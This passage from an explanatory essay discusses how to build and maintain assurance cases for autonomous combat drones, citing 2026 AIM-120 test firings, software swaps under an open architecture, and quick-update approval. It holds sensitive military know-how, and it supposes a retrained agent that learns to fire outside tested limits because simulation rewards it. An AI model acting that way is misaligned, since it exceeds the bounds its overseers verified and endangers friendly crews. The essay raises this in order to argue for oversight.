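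The third claim is the weakest because the evidence for it depends on what the enemy and friendly pilots do. If the CCA loses sight of a contact flying at 300 metres per second for ten seconds, the contact could be anywhere within three kilometres of its last known position. A friendly fighter chasing it may be in the same area. The software could then detect the friendly aircraft, give it the contact's track number and fire, even if the interlock worked as its designers had proved it would.

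Electronic identification helps, but it isn't enough. Friendly aircraft answer a coded radio query, so a correct answer is a good reason to hold fire. A missing answer is only weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because jamming or a broken transponder would also prevent a reply. A better rule would cancel the permission whenever tracking stops for more than, say, two seconds. The CCA would lose some good shots, but the approvers could test the resulting claim much more easily.

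Invented figures illustrate why it is useful to find the weakest step. Suppose the third claim fails once in 100 lost links and each of the other four fails once in 10,000. The chance that at least one fails is then at most 1.04%. Making the other four perfect would reduce it only to 1%, while halving the third claim's failure rate would reduce it to 0.54%. Real approvers would rarely have figures this exact, but they could still use the comparison to decide where to focus the next month of testing.

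Assurance cases can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a safety case. In 2009 an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious dangers. An approver should therefore pay someone independent to try to refute the argument, and should be suspicious of a case with no stated doubts.

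### The 2026 missile firings

Several claims in the table concern the connection between the operator, the aircraft and the missile. The Air Force tested this connection in 2026. In a firing made public on 15 July, a YFQ-44A over the Mojave Desert launched an AIM-120 from under its wing at a target that existed only as data.

Anduril told Breaking Defense that its software received a target track, an operator instructed the aircraft to engage that target, and the aircraft fired (*In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone*, 2026). Gen. Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, said the missile "was tracking the target". The missile's radar had no real aircraft to find, so he probably meant that the missile followed the position data it received.

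Accounts differ on whether the missile carried a warhead. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Air Force Times, 2026) reports that an Air Force spokesperson called it inert. But *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) points to coloured bands on the missile that normally indicate an explosive warhead and a fuelled motor. The difference hardly matters for guidance, but it matters to weapons safety reviewers because carrying and handling a live warhead on an uncrewed aircraft would be a further step.

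In November a YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 from its internal bay at another digital target. D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*, calls this missile live. A missile fired from a bay has to clear the doors and the disturbed air around the opening, so the test gave engineers evidence about separation that the Fury's firing couldn't provide. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) doesn't report who authorised the release. The Air Force's general policy requires a human to authorise it, but there is no public account of the sequence like Anduril's.

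Both aircraft carried inert missiles before the firings. The YFQ-42A's flights with them tested its handling, its data link to the missile and whether it carried out operators' commands precisely, according to a release that Rogoway quotes. The firings then showed that each design could launch a missile on command without damaging itself. This is good evidence of weapons integration, although it comes from one reported firing of each design.

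The firings provide almost no evidence about the software's judgement. The testers had supplied the target, so the software didn't have to decide whether a radar contact was an enemy, a friend or a decoy. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that a friendly aircraft flew near the target or that anyone jammed the link. Gen. Dale White, who oversees major weapons programmes, said the tests showed that CCAs can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". In the assurance case, the firings support the claims about commands and release but do not strengthen the weakest step.

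A firing at a real target tests more of the system because the missile has to find a physical object and reach it. Breaking Defense reports that in December 2025 Australia's air force used an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet made by Boeing, to hit a fighter-class target drone with an AIM-120. To test judgement as well, a range could fly two similar drones with different assigned identities, interrupt the link after the pilot approves an attack on one, and let their paths cross. The CCA's missile could still be simulated in this test.

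### What evidence survives a change

The approvers sign off a particular combination of aircraft, software and weapon, and that combination will soon change. Lockheed Martin's engineers could correct an AI agent and reload it on the X-62A within hours. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) also lets the Air Force change software suppliers, and The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026) reports that such swaps shouldn't need extensive modifications to the aircraft.

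A-GRA standardises how the mission software and the aircraft exchange information. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) describes how the company used it to connect Collins's Sidekick to the YFQ-42A's flight controls. A common interface saves a great deal of engineering and lets testers reuse their tools, but it doesn't ensure that different software packages behave the same way. If a pilot orders "hold", two packages may both receive the order correctly, yet one may circle while the other keeps patrolling.

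After a change to the aircraft, old evidence remains valid only if it didn't rely on the part that changed. If the AI agent is replaced, wind-tunnel data about a missile leaving the bay are still valid, because they don't depend on which agent gave the command. But a record of 300,000 simulated sorties without a friendly-fire incident is evidence only about the agent that flew them, so none of those sorties count toward approving the new one.

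| Change | Evidence that mostly survives | What testers must rerun |
|---|---|---|
| New entries in the threat library | Flight, structure and weapon release | Missions involving the new and similar threats, and false alarms |
| Retrained agent from the same supplier | Flight controls, interlock and simulator checks | All tests of tactics, searches for failures and limits, and a sample of flights |
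| Another supplier's mission package | Airframe, interlock and missile separation | The same tests, plus timing, pilots' orders, reports and lost-link behaviour |
| New flight autonomy | Structure, and some tests of tactical decisions | Handling, every backup manoeuvre, and the agent's performance with the new controls |
| New missile | Basic flight without the missile | Carriage, separation, release logic, legal review and tactics |

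Evidence about hardware can stop being valid if a new agent uses the hardware differently. Suppose engineers have shown that a missile separates safely in level flight and in turns of up to 3 g. The old agent always fired within those limits, but the retrained one learns to fire in 5 g turns because that works better in simulation. The separation tests don't cover those launches, even though the missile and the aircraft are unchanged. An interlock that allows firing only within the tested conditions would keep the old evidence valid.

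Retraining the AI can introduce dangerous failures even when it raises the average score. If a new version succeeds in 9,700 of 10,000 scenarios and the old one succeeded in 9,500, the new version could have fixed 300 failures and introduced 100 others, including the only ones that endanger a crewed fighter. Testers should run both versions on identical scenarios and examine each case that got worse.

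Directive 3000.09 requires developers to check that modifications made after operational testing haven't weakened critical safety features. An autonomous weapon that has already passed senior review needs another review if changes to its algorithms, missions, targets or expected countermeasures fundamentally alter how it works. Whether retraining does so is a matter of judgement, because changing a few numbers in a network might alter nothing important or might make the aircraft search for a different kind of target.

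### Fast updates and re-approval

The case for updating an agent quickly is strong in a war. If an enemy has found a decoy that reliably fools the current agent, leaving the agent unchanged is also dangerous. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) reports that Pentagon memoranda from January 2026 call for AI work at "wartime speed". The U.S. Air Force's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* (2026) quotes a programme official who wants to change tactics across the fleet quickly enough to stay ahead of the threat.

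Suppose a new radar mode raises losses to 5% of sorties, and a retrained agent would bring them down to 1%. At 50 sorties a day, waiting 30 days for approval would mean losing 60 more aircraft than if the agent were released immediately, while waiting two days would mean losing four more.

But the new agent may contain a fault. If a faulty version would lose the aircraft on 20% of sorties, the expected loss rate of an untested update is 1% plus 19 percentage points times the chance of a fault. This equals the old agent's 5% when the chance of a fault is about 21%. On aircraft losses alone, commanders should release the update at once if they think a fault is less likely than that.

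That calculation leaves out the risk to people nearby. A fault that makes the aircraft turn too late can destroy aircraft, but a fault in choosing targets can kill a friendly pilot. An update would also spread the same fault to the whole fleet, perhaps overnight. The enemy may even have provoked the update by showing a decoy pattern that engineers would react to predictably. So a fast approval route is easier to justify for missile evasion than for anything that affects target selection or weapon release.

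Approvers can do much of their work before an update exists. US medical regulators let makers of AI devices submit a plan for the changes they expect to make and how they will test them. Once the regulators approve the plan, changes that follow it don't need a new application. A similar plan for a CCA could let engineers retrain evasion tactics on new missile data, as long as the permission rules, the interlock and the inputs stay the same. The update would have to pass a fixed set of simulations and fresh hidden tests, then fly on a few aircraft before the rest received it. A new target type or supplier would still need full approval.

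The aircraft must also be able to prove which software version it is running. Its computer can check a digital signature before accepting mission software and block weapon release if the version isn't approved for that airframe and missile. These checks are particularly important if crews can load agents on the flight line or switch packages in mid-air. The previous approved version should stay on board, but reverting to it is safe only if testers have checked it with the current maps, threat library and flight controls.

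An approval can become invalid even if the software doesn't change. The legal review may have assumed empty airspace that now contains airliners, or the missile models may no longer match what the enemy fires. The approving officials should list the events that suspend the approval, such as an attack on the wrong contact, an unexplained departure from an order or a missile that outperforms every model in the simulator. They should also name the person who can stop the fleet from firing on the same day as such an event, because the same agent may fly another 50 sorties before a committee meets.
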